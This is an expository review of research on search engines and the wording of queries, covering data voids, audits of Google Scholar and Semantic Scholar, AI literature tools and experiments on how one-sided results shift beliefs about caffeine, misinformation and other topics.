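Web results can take on the slant of a query when few pages match it and those pages all come from the side that uses its wording. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) uses the term "data void" for search terms on which the available material is scarce, absent or deeply problematic. A search engine can only rank pages that exist, so if reputable writers never use a phrase, pages by the people who do use it can reach the top of the results with little competition.

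Golebiewski and boyd's best-known example is the phrase "black on white crime". Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston, South Carolina, in June 2015, wrote that he had typed it into Google after reading about Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager shot dead in Florida. The first website he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group, and had page after page about murders of white people by Black people. Roof wrote that he had "never been the same since that day". According to Golebiewski and boyd, only white supremacist communities were making websites that used the phrase.

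The murderer's own account of his motives cannot establish what he would have done without the search. He also wrote that he had decided before searching that the man who shot Martin was in the right. But the account shows how a query can lead from a fairly common opinion to an extreme source in one step. After the murders, journalists wrote about the phrase, which gave the search engines other pages to show. White nationalists then moved to a new phrase, "white victims of crimes by blacks". Golebiewski and boyd argue that deleting bad pages would not solve the problem, because new ones can easily replace them as long as nothing better exists.

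Activists, broadcasters and politicians can supply such phrases by telling their audiences what to search for, knowing what the engine will return. *Analysis of search queries suggested by a Swedish climate obstruction network* searched a Swedish press database for 25 phrases suggested by a network that works against climate action, and found 240 items, 204 of which told readers to "google" the phrase. *Google, data voids, and the dynamics of the politics of exclusion* (Norocel and Lewandowski, 2023) tested German and Swedish queries about migration that ranged from mainstream to extreme-right vocabulary. It found that extreme-right sources could reach top positions on Google, partly because the engine relies on how popular a source is.

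Voids of this kind seem to be rare. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) collected 1.4 million queries that people on social media had urged others to search for, and ran them through Google three times between October 2023 and September 2024. Their best model classified between 0.44 and 1.16 per cent of the results pages as low-quality data voids. Ordinary searches probably hit voids less often, since nobody has chosen them to make a point. Google placed a warning about unreliable results on only 0.021 per cent of the pages in the first round and 0.015 per cent in the second. The warning did not appear in the third round, although many of the queries that used to trigger it still returned low-quality sites.

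### When slant gets through

Results are most likely to take on a query's slant when the query contains one side's claim or vocabulary and the web has enough pages on that side to fill the first page of results. The slant tends to disappear when the query is a name or an official term that everyone uses, when a few general sources cover the whole subject, or when the question has an official answer. Strict quality standards reduce the slant when one side relies mainly on disreputable sites, but have much less effect when both sides have reputable ones.

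The query "caffeine health risks" meets the conditions for its slant to carry over into the results. It names one side, and hospitals, newspapers and universities have published so much about both caffeine's risks and its benefits that a search engine can return ten respectable pages about the risks alone. Everyday health questions are therefore a more promising place to look for the narrow search effect than election campaigns, although most audits study elections. The slant is also harder for a reader to notice here than on an extremist site, because each article may be accurate and the only fault is in what the list leaves out.

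## Do academic search engines do the same?

Academic search engines index research papers instead of the whole web. Google Scholar is the most popular, and Semantic Scholar, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an alternative. Both include respectable papers on either side of many questions, so their results might favor the view a query implies, as web search results can.

Kacperski, Bielig and colleagues (2024), in *Examining bias perpetuation in academic search engines*, tested this by searching both engines for the risks and the benefits of three health topics (coffee, vaccines and covid vaccines) and three technologies (the internet, social media and cryptocurrencies). The two queries on each topic differed by one word, as in "coffee consumption health risks" and "coffee consumption health benefits". From 1 to 8 September 2022, automated browsers in Frankfurt and Ohio ran each query up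 to 16 times a day on each engine and saved the top ten results. Neither the location nor the browser made a significant difference.

The researchers then scored 242 abstracts. An abstract got +1 if it confirmed only benefits, −1 if it confirmed only risks, and 0 if it confirmed both or neither. One researcher scored all of them and the others rescored 60, with close agreement. Most abstracts (143) scored 0, while 57 scored +1 and 35 scored −1.

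### Large gaps for technology, small or reversed ones for health

The table shows the gap between the average score for the "benefits" query and the average for the "risks" query, calculated as benefits minus risks. A positive gap means the results shifted in the same direction as the query. The largest possible gap is 2.

| Topic | Google Scholar | Semantic Scholar |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | −0.17 | 0.11 |
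| Vaccines | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Covid vaccines | 0.15 | −0.33 |
| Internet | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Social media | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Cryptocurrencies | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Average, health | 0.19 | −0.05 |
| Average, technology | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Average, all six | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Averaged across all six topics, the gap is almost the same on Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, and nearly twice the main effect of 0.195 that Kacperski and colleagues report. That figure is misleading, as is their conclusion that Semantic Scholar showed less disparity overall. Their statistical model lets the effect of the query vary by subject and by engine, so the coefficient labelled "query" is the effect in one reference case, health topics on Google Scholar.

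The claim about Semantic Scholar comes from another coefficient, −0.254, which compares the engines only on health topics. On all three technology topics, Semantic Scholar had the larger gap. Its average gap for health is low partly because the reversed result for covid vaccines cancels out two small gaps in the expected direction.

The gap between two lists doesn't show which way either one leans, but the supplementary material lets us work this out for Semantic Scholar. Searching for the risks of cryptocurrencies gave an average of −0.67, equivalent to two thirds of the abstracts confirming only risks and the rest being balanced. Searching for the benefits gave +0.20. For the internet, the averages were −0.50 for risks and +0.10 for benefits, and for social media they were −0.33 and +0.44. On each of these topics, someone searching for risks and someone searching for benefits would have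 seen lists that leaned in opposite directions.

The results were different for coffee, where all four lists leaned towards benefits. On Semantic Scholar, the "risks" query averaged +0.22 and the "benefits" query +0.33, while on Google Scholar they averaged +0.38 and +0.21. A coffee sceptic who searched either engine for health risks would have found more abstracts that confirmed only benefits than abstracts that confirmed only risks.

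### Why a search for risks can return benefits

Kacperski and colleagues suspect that the engines give a lot of weight to the word "risks", even when a paper confirms benefits. This is plausible in medicine, where "risk" commonly describes the chance of falling ill. A paper which finds that covid vaccines cut the risk of going to hospital reports a benefit, but it may never use the word "benefit". Few papers find that cryptocurrency reduces a risk. This difference could explain why wording mattered more for technology than for health, although the audit did not test it.

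Controversy does not explain the pattern. In a survey, 72 people rated vaccines and covid vaccines as far more polarising than coffee. But the gap on Google Scholar was large for vaccines and small for covid vaccines, and neither topic had a large gap in the expected direction on Semantic Scholar.

The results for single topics are also less certain than they look. All are statistically significant, but the 27,677 rows of data came from only about 240 abstracts, because the browsers saved each list up to 128 times. Saving the same list repeatedly doesn't show what the engine would have returned for a slightly different query. With ten papers in a list, the reversal for coffee on Google Scholar amounts to about two abstracts scoring 0 instead of +1, and the reversal for covid vaccines on Semantic Scholar amounts to about three. The technology gaps are more convincing because they are mostly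 larger and all six are in the same direction.

The audit had no neutral query because the researchers found it hard to decide what would count as neutral. It therefore supports "amplify" only in its mildest sense, that results can change with the query. Whether an engine should do anything else is a separate question. Kacperski and colleagues suggest that later audits could try "coffee effects" or "coffee risks and benefits", or choose topics on which systematic reviews have already established what the evidence shows.

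### How the two engines rank papers

Google says Scholar weighs a paper's full text, where it appeared, who wrote it, and how often and how recently other papers have cited it. Jordan and Tsai (2023), in *‘Sort by relevance’*, summarise attempts to work out the weights from outside Google. Citation counts have the most influence, and a search word matters more in a paper's title than in its body. The ranking also favours papers in English. In Scopus, a large subscription database, by contrast, citations had no effect on the order of results.

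Semantic Scholar published its method in *Building a Better Search Engine for Semantic Scholar* (Feldman, 2020). A keyword search of about 190 million papers picked out 1,000 candidates, and a model trained on users' clicks ranked them. The model used 22 features, and the most important was how much of the query appeared in the paper's title. Recent and much-cited papers also ranked higher. A final rule moved papers that matched every word of the query to the top.

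Feldman's selection of training data probably makes the model give more weight to the query's words. He discarded about a third of the click records as noise, keeping a record only if the papers the user clicked were ahead of all the others in at least one respect: citations, recency, or how well the title, authors or journal matched the query. Suppose someone searches for the risks of coffee, then clicks on an older, little-cited paper about its benefits. The filter would usually discard that click, so the model would learn little from people who chose papers with an opposing view.

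Kacperski and colleagues chose Semantic Scholar partly because it uses language models to analyse meaning, and they expected it to behave differently from Google Scholar. But the Semantic Scholar ranking Feldman described relied largely on matching words. That may be why its technology results were no better, though the engine could have changed by the time of the audit.

Ranking by citation count counteracts the slant of a query, as the hospital's good reputation did in the caffeine example. But it also favours established views, so someone who already holds the standard view will see it confirmed by its most cited defenders. The academics Jordan and Tsai interviewed found Google Scholar's top results useful as background, but often too broad or dated to reflect current debates.

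### Running the same search twice

A researcher who reports a search should be able to run it again and get the same papers. Kacperski and colleagues cite earlier tests in which repeated Google Scholar searches did not return the same papers. *Irreproducibility in searches of scientific literature* compared identical searches run from different institutions. Google Scholar found the most papers every time, but the number varied more than on any other platform. Among subscription databases, the number also varied on Web of Science but was consistent on Scopus.

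Some of this variation arises because universities buy access to different parts of Web of Science, so the same search covers different collections. Databases also add papers between searches, and an update during the test probably explains why PubMed, the main free database for medicine, returned different lists. Google Scholar's variation is harder to explain because Google publishes little about how it works.

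Google Scholar's top results vary less than the total number of results it returns. In the comparison between institutions, the first twenty papers were fairly consistent. *Searching for Programme theories for a realist evaluation* reports that two researchers who each ran the same Google Scholar searches on pressure ulcers got identical first five pages, although their ordinary Google results differed. But Jordan and Tsai, who asked twelve academics to search Google Scholar for "climate change" between August and October 2022, found that the first ten papers changed during that period.

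Unstable totals therefore matter little to someone who reads only the first page, and they will not protect that person from a slanted query. They are a serious problem for a reviewer who must find every relevant paper and document the search.

### Using several engines

All 14 academic platforms that Jordan and Tsai examined could sort by relevance, and 12 did so by default. Only eight explained what relevance meant. The researchers also surveyed 101 academics, about half of them in Britain. Of those who answered a question about how Google Scholar orders its results, 36 per cent either did not know or only mentioned an unexplained algorithm.

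Many of the academics coped by searching on several platforms. *Don't sort by relevance*, the University of Cambridge's summary of the study, points out that none of them had the same worry about the other platforms, though many of those also rank papers by undisclosed methods.

Using a second search engine helps to find papers that the first lacks or ranks low. It helps much less with a slanted query, because people usually reuse the same query. In the audit, changing "risks" to "benefits" in the cryptocurrency query changed the results a lot on both engines. Jordan also advises academics to switch off sorting by relevance. Sorting by date removes the advantage of highly cited papers, but the results will still be papers that match the words typed.

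### How systematic reviewers search

A systematic review tries to find and assess all the research on a question. Its authors set out their method in advance, including which kinds of study will count. They search several databases and check every result against their criteria, often with two people working separately. If a search returns 3,000 results and they check them all, the order of the results makes no difference.

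Their queries also avoid taking a side. Reviewers combine search words with the operators AND, OR and NOT, known as Boolean operators. A review of coffee and heart disease might use this query:

(coffee OR caffeine) AND ("heart disease" OR stroke OR "blood pressure")

The query includes the subject and the outcomes but not whether coffee makes them better or worse, so it matches studies that found harm and studies that found protection equally well. Reviewers publish the exact query and the date so that others can repeat and criticise the search.

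Google Scholar is a poor main source for this kind of work. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that it shows at most 1,000 results and matches words anywhere in a paper, including the list of references. A reviewer could have to sort through papers that mention coffee once and still miss a relevant paper ranked 1,001st. Reviewers usually rely on databases such as PubMed and Scopus, and use Google Scholar to find papers that those databases miss.

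The choice of words still matters in a systematic search. Ruiter (2026), in *Towards Citation Justice*, gives the example of a search for "Indigenous" AND "dementia", which found 298 papers in Web of Science in June 2025. That search would miss a paper that used only "Aboriginal" or "First Nations". Reviewers can reduce this problem by adding synonyms, but they have to think of them first. They also cannot find studies that nobody published or posted, which is a problem if journals prefer striking results.

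Reviewers lose this protection if they take shortcuts. Jordan and Tsai warn against screening only the results that a platform ranks as most relevant, and they consider rapid reviews, which have shorter timetables, especially vulnerable.

### Asking an AI tool for papers

Many researchers now use tools that accept a whole question instead of keywords. Google launched its version, Scholar Labs, in November 2025 (Price, 2025, *AI + Google Scholar*). According to *Eliot* (2026), it splits a question into topics and relationships, searches Google Scholar for each, and explains why each paper is relevant. Tay reports that it evaluates at most 300 results. Another tool, Consensus, shows how far the papers it finds agree, while Scite labels citations by whether they support or contradict the cited claim.

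These features could reduce or increase the effect of a slanted question. A tool that splits up the question might search for the benefits of coffee even if the user asked only about risks, and readers can use Scite's labels to find a paper's critics. But a tool that checks each paper against the question could reject the papers on benefits as irrelevant. A display of agreement covers only the papers the tool found, so if the question brought up mainly papers on one side, the display would show more agreement than there is in the whole literature.

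Recent tests have mostly measured whether the tools find the right papers. In *Literature discovery with natural language queries*, Kiepura, Lam and colleagues (2025) gave nine platforms 60 precise requests, half of them for papers containing an unusual combination of keywords. For the keyword requests, an average of 1 per cent of the papers from Consensus and 3 per cent of those from Elicit, another AI tool, contained all the keywords, compared with 64 per cent from Google Scholar. When a language model first turned the request into a keyword query for Google Scholar, the figure rose to 96 per cent. The researchers tested only free versions, and the tools have probably improved since. Loose matching might even make the results of a slanted query less slanted, but requests for exact keywords cannot test this.

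*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared AI tools with a manual review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings thunderstorms to north-west Europe. The tools found most or all of the important articles. They missed older articles more often than recent ones, and reached some publishers' articles much more easily than others'. Users could not have seen these gaps from the answers alone. Such gaps would slant an answer only if the missing papers tended to favour one side, for example because opinion had changed over time.

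Systematic reviewers cannot easily apply their methods to these tools. *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* (2026) tested five of them, including ChatGPT and Consensus, and none had a setting for Boolean operators.

One participant in *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) raised the possibility that AI tools make animal experiments sound more applicable to humans than the studies justify. Such a slant would not depend on the user's wording, and noticing it would take expertise, since checking that the cited papers exist would not reveal it. The audit of the six topics suggests testing for slant that does come from wording by asking each tool about risks, about benefits and about both, then comparing the papers it returns.

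### What researchers do with the results

Kacperski and colleagues tested search engines without showing the results to readers. They cite evidence that scientists' prior beliefs influence how they search for and select information, but say that research on how scientists' queries interact with academic search engines is still lacking. They call for large-scale records of real behaviour. We cannot tell from the audit how many researchers would type "cryptocurrency use risks", or whether the results would change their beliefs or the papers they cite.

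The effect probably depends on how much the searcher already knows. A specialist has read many of the main papers and may notice that some are missing. A student who starts with the first page of results, or a parent looking for evidence about vaccines, lacks the background to do this. Kacperski and colleagues mention a study by Wharton-Michael and Wharton-Clark in which parents opposed to vaccination searched for evidence using only negative phrases. They recommend comparing how novices and highly trained scientists search, which they say has received little attention.

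## Do people's beliefs move with the results they are given?

One-sided results matter only if people believe them, and readers might dismiss whatever contradicts their views, as the students in the 1979 capital punishment study seemed to do. To test whether searching changes beliefs, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned each person a query. The people who searched for the risks of caffeine therefore had, on average, the same prior beliefs as those who searched for its benefits, so any difference in their beliefs afterwards came from the search.

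They ran this experiment on the six topics from their survey of queries, with 1,658 people. Each person typed the assigned query into Google, uploaded a screenshot of the results and rated the topic on a seven-point scale. The table gives the difference between the two groups as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary within a group). The last column shows how often a randomly chosen person given the first query would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

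| Opposite queries | *d* | First group higher |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy is good / bad | 1.39 | 84% |
| Caffeine health benefits / risks | 1.08 | 78% |
| Bitcoin is good / bad for society | 0.69 | 69% |
| Gas prices will go up / down | 0.54 | 65% |
| Coronavirus will lead to inflation / deflation | 0.50 | 64% |
| Crime rates will go up / down | 0.29 | 58% |

On every topic, beliefs differed in the direction of the query by a statistically significant amount. The effects were smallest for the three forecasts about prices and crime. This may be because an article about next year's gas prices usually covers the reasons for both a rise and a fall, so opposite queries find similar material. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky said that the two caffeine queries mostly brought up different pages, sometimes from the same website.

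The caffeine experiment also had a third group, which searched for both benefits and risks. Its average rating was 4.43, compared with 5.06 for the benefits group and 3.51 for the risks group. The 1.55-point gap is therefore between two one-sided searches. Compared with searching for both, searching for benefits raised ratings by 0.63 of a point and searching for risks lowered them by 0.92.

### Was it the results or the label?

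Being told to search for "caffeine health risks" might itself make people think of risks or guess what the researchers wanted to hear. To check this, Leung and Urminsky gave another 251 people one of the three caffeine queries, then showed everyone the results for the broad query as if they were the results for their own. Beliefs did not differ between the three groups.

With about 84 people in each group, this test could have missed a small effect of the label, but probably not one close to 1.08. It covered only caffeine, so it is less reassuring about crime, where the whole effect was 0.29. It also doesn't rule out that participants guessed the study's purpose from the links themselves. Someone who sees ten links about the dangers of caffeine and is then asked how healthy it is may feel that the researchers expect a low rating.

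In a later experiment, Leung and Urminsky assigned queries without telling participants. They asked people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, write their own query and enter it into what was described as a new search engine. Whatever the query, the engine added either "health benefits" or "health risks" at random to the name of the food or drink and showed the top ten Google results for that phrase. People then summarised what they had found and rated the food or drink. Of the 801 people recruited, 674 gave usable responses.

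Those who saw results about benefits gave an average rating of 4.30, and those who saw results about risks gave 3.62. The published effect size of *d* = 1.97, which would be the largest in the series, cannot be right. For two groups of similar size, *d* is about twice the *t* statistic divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom. The published *t* is 4.51 with 672 degrees of freedom, so *d* is about 0.35. The other numbers imply a standard deviation close to 1.97, so someone probably printed the standard deviation in place of the effect size. The same seems to have happened with the 1.93 reported for the analysis that left out people who wanted to confirm their beliefs.

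An effect of 0.35 is a third of the one for caffeine, partly because people rated many different foods, so their ratings varied more and the same gap in points gives a smaller *d*. But the gap itself was also smaller, at 0.68 of a point compared with 1.55. Some foods may have little written about one side, so that a search for the risks of blueberries finds mostly pages saying there are few. Some people may also have paid less attention to results that did not fit what they had typed, although on average people rated both kinds as similarly useful and relevant.

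### A drink to take home

Because questionnaire ratings have no consequences for participants, Leung and Urminsky also looked at a choice that had a small one. In a laboratory, 346 Dutch undergraduates searched Google for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, summarised what they found and rated their beliefs. They then chose a caffeinated or caffeine-free energy drink to take home. Among those who had searched for benefits, 52 per cent took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36 per cent of those who had searched for risks.

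The query therefore changed the choice of about one student in six. The gap in beliefs was 1.25 points, or a *d* of about 0.9, so a large difference in stated belief went with a moderate difference in behaviour. That seems reasonable, since people also choose energy drinks for their taste or because they have an essay to finish. The students had just written a summary about benefits or risks and then given a rating, which may have made them want to choose consistently. The experiment had no group with a neutral query, so we can't tell whether reading about benefits attracted people to caffeine, reading about risks put them off, or both.

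### One test of the whole chain

In all these experiments, people were randomly assigned what to search for or which results to see. The experiments show that results influence beliefs, but not that the queries people choose themselves keep their beliefs in place. Only one of Leung and Urminsky's experiments tracked people from their prior belief to their query to their belief after searching, and also had a comparison group that read more balanced results.

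In that experiment, 751 people rated how healthy they thought caffeine was and wrote a query to learn more. Half then searched Google with their own query, while the other half had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks". Everyone rated caffeine again afterwards.

The slope from prior to post-search belief measures how much of the initial difference between people remained after they searched. A slope of 1 would mean that two people who started a point apart also ended a point apart on average, and a slope of 0 would mean that prior beliefs made no difference. The reported slope was 0.64 for people using their own queries and 0.55 for people using the broad query, so prior beliefs persisted strongly in both groups, and somewhat more in the first.

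The reported difference between the groups is 0.14, but 0.64 minus 0.55 is only 0.09. This is probably because 0.64 leaves out the part of the link that runs through the wording of the query, which Leung and Urminsky estimate separately at 0.045. Their reported degrees of freedom are consistent with a model that also includes the query's direction. Adding the two parts gives a total slope of about 0.69, which is 0.14 more than 0.55.

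On these figures, a coffee sceptic at 3 and a coffee lover at 5 would end up about 1.4 points apart after searching in their own words and 1.1 points apart after the broad search, a difference of about 0.3 points. The experiment therefore found that searching can amplify bias in people's beliefs as well as in the results they see. But the estimate is imprecise: for each point of initial disagreement, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.27, so the true value could be close to nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

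The path through wording is also much smaller than the total difference between the groups, 0.045 compared with 0.14. The interval is wide, so chance could account for this. The ratings of the queries could also have missed some of their slant, which would make the path look weaker than it was. Or the imposed broad query may have done more than remove slant. It asked for both sides by name, which many people's own neutral queries did not, and pages that set benefits against risks may be unusually good at changing minds. If so, part of the 0.14 comes from how helpful the imposed query was, and would be there even if nobody's wording reflected their beliefs.

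### How much does this matter in an ordinary search?

A rough calculation can join the first half of the chain to the second. Take a correlation of 0.2 between belief and query, which is typical of the survey, and suppose that opposite results leave people's beliefs *d* = 1 apart. This is generous, because four of the six topics had a smaller effect. If half of all searchers typed one query and half typed the opposite, then a *d* of 1 would be equivalent to a correlation between query and post-search belief of

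$$r=\frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+4}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{5}}\approx 0.45$$

Multiplying this by 0.2 gives 0.09. Someone whose prior belief is one standard deviation higher than another person's would therefore end up 0.09 standard deviations higher because of how the two worded their searches. On the caffeine scale, that is a little over a tenth of a point.

Even this figure is too high, because it assumes that everyone writes a directional query. In the survey, only a quarter of people did so for caffeine. If the other three quarters write neutral queries and get results halfway between the extremes, the correlation between query and post-search belief falls from 0.45 to about 0.24, and the product falls to 0.05, very close to the 0.045 that Leung and Urminsky measured when people used their own queries. The two figures are roughly comparable, since people rated caffeine on the same scale before and after.

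Experiments with assigned queries greatly overstate how much search results change beliefs in ordinary searching. They give every participant a slanted query, which most people would not have written. They also compare queries slanted in opposite directions, although the realistic alternative to a slanted query is usually a neutral one. Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that a search for the "health effects" of caffeine returned a mix of results. Random assignment also led many participants to search against their own leanings and move away from what they had believed. People who choose their own slanted queries do this less often.

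A small average effect can include a large effect on a few people. Someone who thinks caffeine is harmful and searches for "caffeine health risks" may end up nearly a point lower on the scale than if they had asked about both sides. The narrow search effect seems to be a considerable problem for the minority who search this way, but a minor influence on what the public believes about caffeine. The influence on public belief could be larger for topics where more people write slanted queries. Coronavirus had the highest share of slanted queries in the survey, but its search results changed beliefs only half as much as caffeine's did.

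How people took part may also matter. Most of Leung and Urminsky's participants came from Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a similar website for small paid tasks. They had to upload a screenshot or write a summary, so they may have read the results more carefully than someone glancing at a phone. But someone worried about a diagnosis will probably read much more closely than a person paid to look up bitcoin. In ordinary life, people can also stop reading or ask a friend.

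### Searching to check a news story

Slanted wording can also come from the news article a person is checking. They may copy words from it into their search, and those words then influence which results they see. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested how searching online affects people's judgments of news articles. On each day of the study, they picked the most popular recent articles from mainstream and low-quality American news sites. Professional fact-checkers rated each article as "true", "false or misleading", or "impossible to determine", and the researchers used the most common rating. They then asked members of the public to judge the same articles, with or without searching online for evidence.

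The table shows, in percentage points, how searching changed the share of people who rated an article as true. The first and last experiments compared people who were asked to search with people who were not. In the other three, the same people judged an article before and after searching.

| Experiment | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
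| 2. New articles, before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. The same articles months later, before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. New articles on Covid-19, before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. New articles, separate groups, searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching increased belief in false articles in every experiment. In the first, the share of people who believed a false article rose from roughly 30 to 36 per cent. In the second, 17.6 per cent of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly called one true changed to false.

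But people who searched also became more likely to believe true articles. In the two experiments with separate groups, belief in true articles rose by more than belief in false ones, so searching made people more inclined to say "true" without making them worse at telling the two apart. In the three before-and-after experiments, belief in false articles rose by more. Those three had no group that judged an article twice without searching, so we can't tell how much people would have changed their minds anyway.

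In the fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues used a browser plug-in to record what people typed and what Google returned. About 9 per cent of the queries were the article's exact headline or web address. Of those about false articles, 77 per cent returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten, compared with 21 per cent of other queries. Excluding the original article reduced these figures to 57 and 18 per cent. One false article claimed that America faced an "engineered famine". Searches with that phrase led to a data void, and 63 per cent of them returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" in front of it did.

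Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a fair number of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This fits the idea that bad results mislead people, but does not prove it, since people who get bad results may differ in other ways. Confirmation bias played at most a small part in who got unreliable results. People whose politics matched an article's slant were only slightly more likely to get them, and the difference was not statistically significant. People with weak digital skills were more likely to paste the headline into the search engine.

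There are reasons for caution about the size of these effects. In the fifth experiment, which found the largest effect, 62 per cent of the people asked to search dropped out, mainly because the plug-in was awkward to use, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Aslett and colleagues also told people who could not find a trusted source to use any source, even one they distrusted, although a further experiment with different wording produced similar effects. The effect was weaker for the articles that fact-checkers most agreed were false. When the researchers kept only articles whose rating would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect remained in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. Searching may do the most harm with misleading stories that fact-checkers also find hard to judge.

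### Whose words are in the query?

Other researchers used the recorded queries to study how people searched. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 765 queries about false articles from the fifth experiment. Of these, 354 (46 per cent) came from searches that ended with the person believing the article.

People who ended up believing a false article had used more of the headline's words in their searches, and kept using them in later queries. When people recognised an article as false, their first query shared fewer words with the headline, and later ones shared fewer still. They also made more queries (1.8 on average, compared with 1.5) and got results from more reliable sites (an average NewsGuard score of 87 out of 100, compared with 83). Elsweiler and colleagues conclude that the problem is how people search, rather than searching itself.

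The data are consistent with that conclusion but can't establish it. Someone who already suspects an article is false has reason to avoid its loaded phrases and to keep searching when the first results support it. Doubt would then explain both the better queries and the correct answer. The same problem arises with beliefs about caffeine, where the belief and the query may share a cause.

Elsweiler and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 200 people each checked one of four misleading articles. Most of them saw a search tip, such as to put the query in their own words. The tips did not significantly change the quality of the sources in the results, so the experiment could not show how better wording would have affected beliefs. They again found that queries closer to the headline returned less reliable sites.

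### When searching corrects a false belief

Searching does not always make false claims more believable. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* (Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki, 2021) examined a prejudiced claim widespread in Japan, that more than 20 per cent of people on welfare are Zainichi Koreans (long-term residents whose families came from Korea under Japanese colonial rule). The true figure is about 1.7 per cent. In the first of two experiments, one group spent five to ten minutes searching to check whether the claim was true, while a comparison group searched for something unrelated. Afterwards, 25.6 per cent of the first group believed the claim, compared with 37.9 per cent of the comparison group.

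Searching changed beliefs most among the people most inclined to believe the claim. Among participants with cold feelings towards South Korea, about half of the comparison group believed the claim, but only about a quarter of those who had looked it up did. Searching made no detectable difference among participants with warmer feelings. Confirmation bias would predict the reverse, with each side finding support for its own view.

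In the second experiment, some of the 2,189 participants were told to look for information that was as agreeable as possible. Their belief in the false claim fell by 14.7 percentage points relative to the comparison group, versus 10.0 points for those told to look for accurate information. Participants may not have understood "agreeable" to mean supporting their own opinion, and Kobayashi and colleagues admit that researchers have no established way to create a motive to seek such support.

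The claim about welfare is well suited to correction because it contains a number that official statistics contradict, and it had circulated long enough for neutral pages to discuss it. Most participants named a factual, neutral site as the most informative one they had found. By contrast, many of the articles in the American experiments were about matters that no reputable site had covered. Searching still increased belief when Aslett and colleagues tested the same articles months later, so age alone does not explain the difference. However, many false stories are never fact-checked. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, where reliable material was plentiful, 104 people who watched misleading videos also found them less credible after searching. Their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

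People in the Japanese experiments who had looked up the claim also felt slightly colder towards Koreans afterwards, even though fewer of them believed it. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the colder feelings to the hostile pages participants came across while searching. A study that measured only feelings or only belief would have missed one of these effects.

People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), people answered questions before and after using web search, an AI chatbot or both. Their confidence rose on all four tasks. On two of the tasks, more people answered correctly after searching, but on another the share who were right fell from 64 to 36 per cent. Someone misled by a search may therefore feel surer than before and have less reason to search again.

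### People who have already made up their minds

Leung and Urminsky chose topics on which they expected people to want information rather than support for an argument. Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that he would expect quite different answers about people's motives on "hot-button political issues". Nuclear energy is partly a political topic, and it had the largest effect of the six. But that effect is an average, so it does not show whether committed opponents of nuclear power changed their beliefs as much as people who had never thought about it.

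Other experiments deliberately exclude people with strong beliefs. In *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, the researchers admitted only people who said they had no strong beliefs about artificial intelligence. This is a sensible way to test whether results can influence opinion, but it makes the effect look larger than it would be in the whole population.

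The Japanese findings suggest that prejudice does not always protect a belief from contrary evidence. The experiments on gun control and capital punishment described earlier also suggest this, since people on both sides shifted their views towards the evidence they read. But in those experiments, the researchers chose the evidence. A committed person who searches freely can skip a page or stop early, and a person who is certain enough may never search.

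Leung and Urminsky measured beliefs straight after the search, so their results don't show how long the changes last. Some of the difference may reflect what people had just read and not a settled opinion. The immediate effect is what matters for a decision made on the spot, such as which drink to take. The effect on a belief held for years could fade within days, or grow if the person searches again with a query based on what they first read. Leung and Urminsky also measured where people's beliefs fell on a scale, not whether those beliefs were right. A broad search that brings coffee lovers and coffee sceptics closer together makes them better informed only if the evidence lies somewhere between their views.

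## Does the order of the list matter, or do people pick what they agree with anyway?

Leung and Urminsky changed people's beliefs by changing which pages they saw. Relevance ranking also determines the order of those pages, which could matter even if the pages stay the same. A search for "caffeine health risks" might return a page about benefits in ninth place, where most people will never open it. But a coffee lover might skip the first eight results and open only that one. The effect of the order depends on whether people choose results more by their position or by whether they agree with them.

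### Why the first result gets the most clicks

Position bias means that people click on high-ranked results partly because of their rank. *America's Digital Shield*, the psychologist Epstein's (2023) testimony to the US Senate, reprints a 2015 paper he wrote with Ronald Robertson. That paper cites an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine. The first result got 32.5 per cent of the clicks, the second got 17.6 per cent, and everything after the first page got 8.5 per cent. The last result on the first page got 2.4 times as many clicks as the first result on the second page. Neighbouring results are usually about equally relevant, so most of that gap probably comes from the effort of going to the next page.

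The gap in clicks between first and second place is harder to interpret, because a good engine puts the best pages first and people would prefer those anyway. Swapping the results separates the effect of position from the appeal of the page. Suppose page A gets clicks from 30 per cent of people in first place and 10 per cent in fifth, while page B gets 24 per cent in first place and 8 per cent in fifth. Moving from fifth place to first triples the clicks for either page, and page A gets 1.25 times as many clicks as page B in either place.

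The three experiments in *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) put results for Covid-19 queries in random order. People clicked more on the higher results but did not rate them as more trustworthy. This fits poorly with an explanation that Epstein's research group favours. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* argues that searches for simple facts teach people to trust the top result, because the correct answer is nearly always there, and that they carry this trust over to questions of opinion. People may instead click on the first result just because they read it first and it looks good enough.

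### How far can a slanted order move voters?

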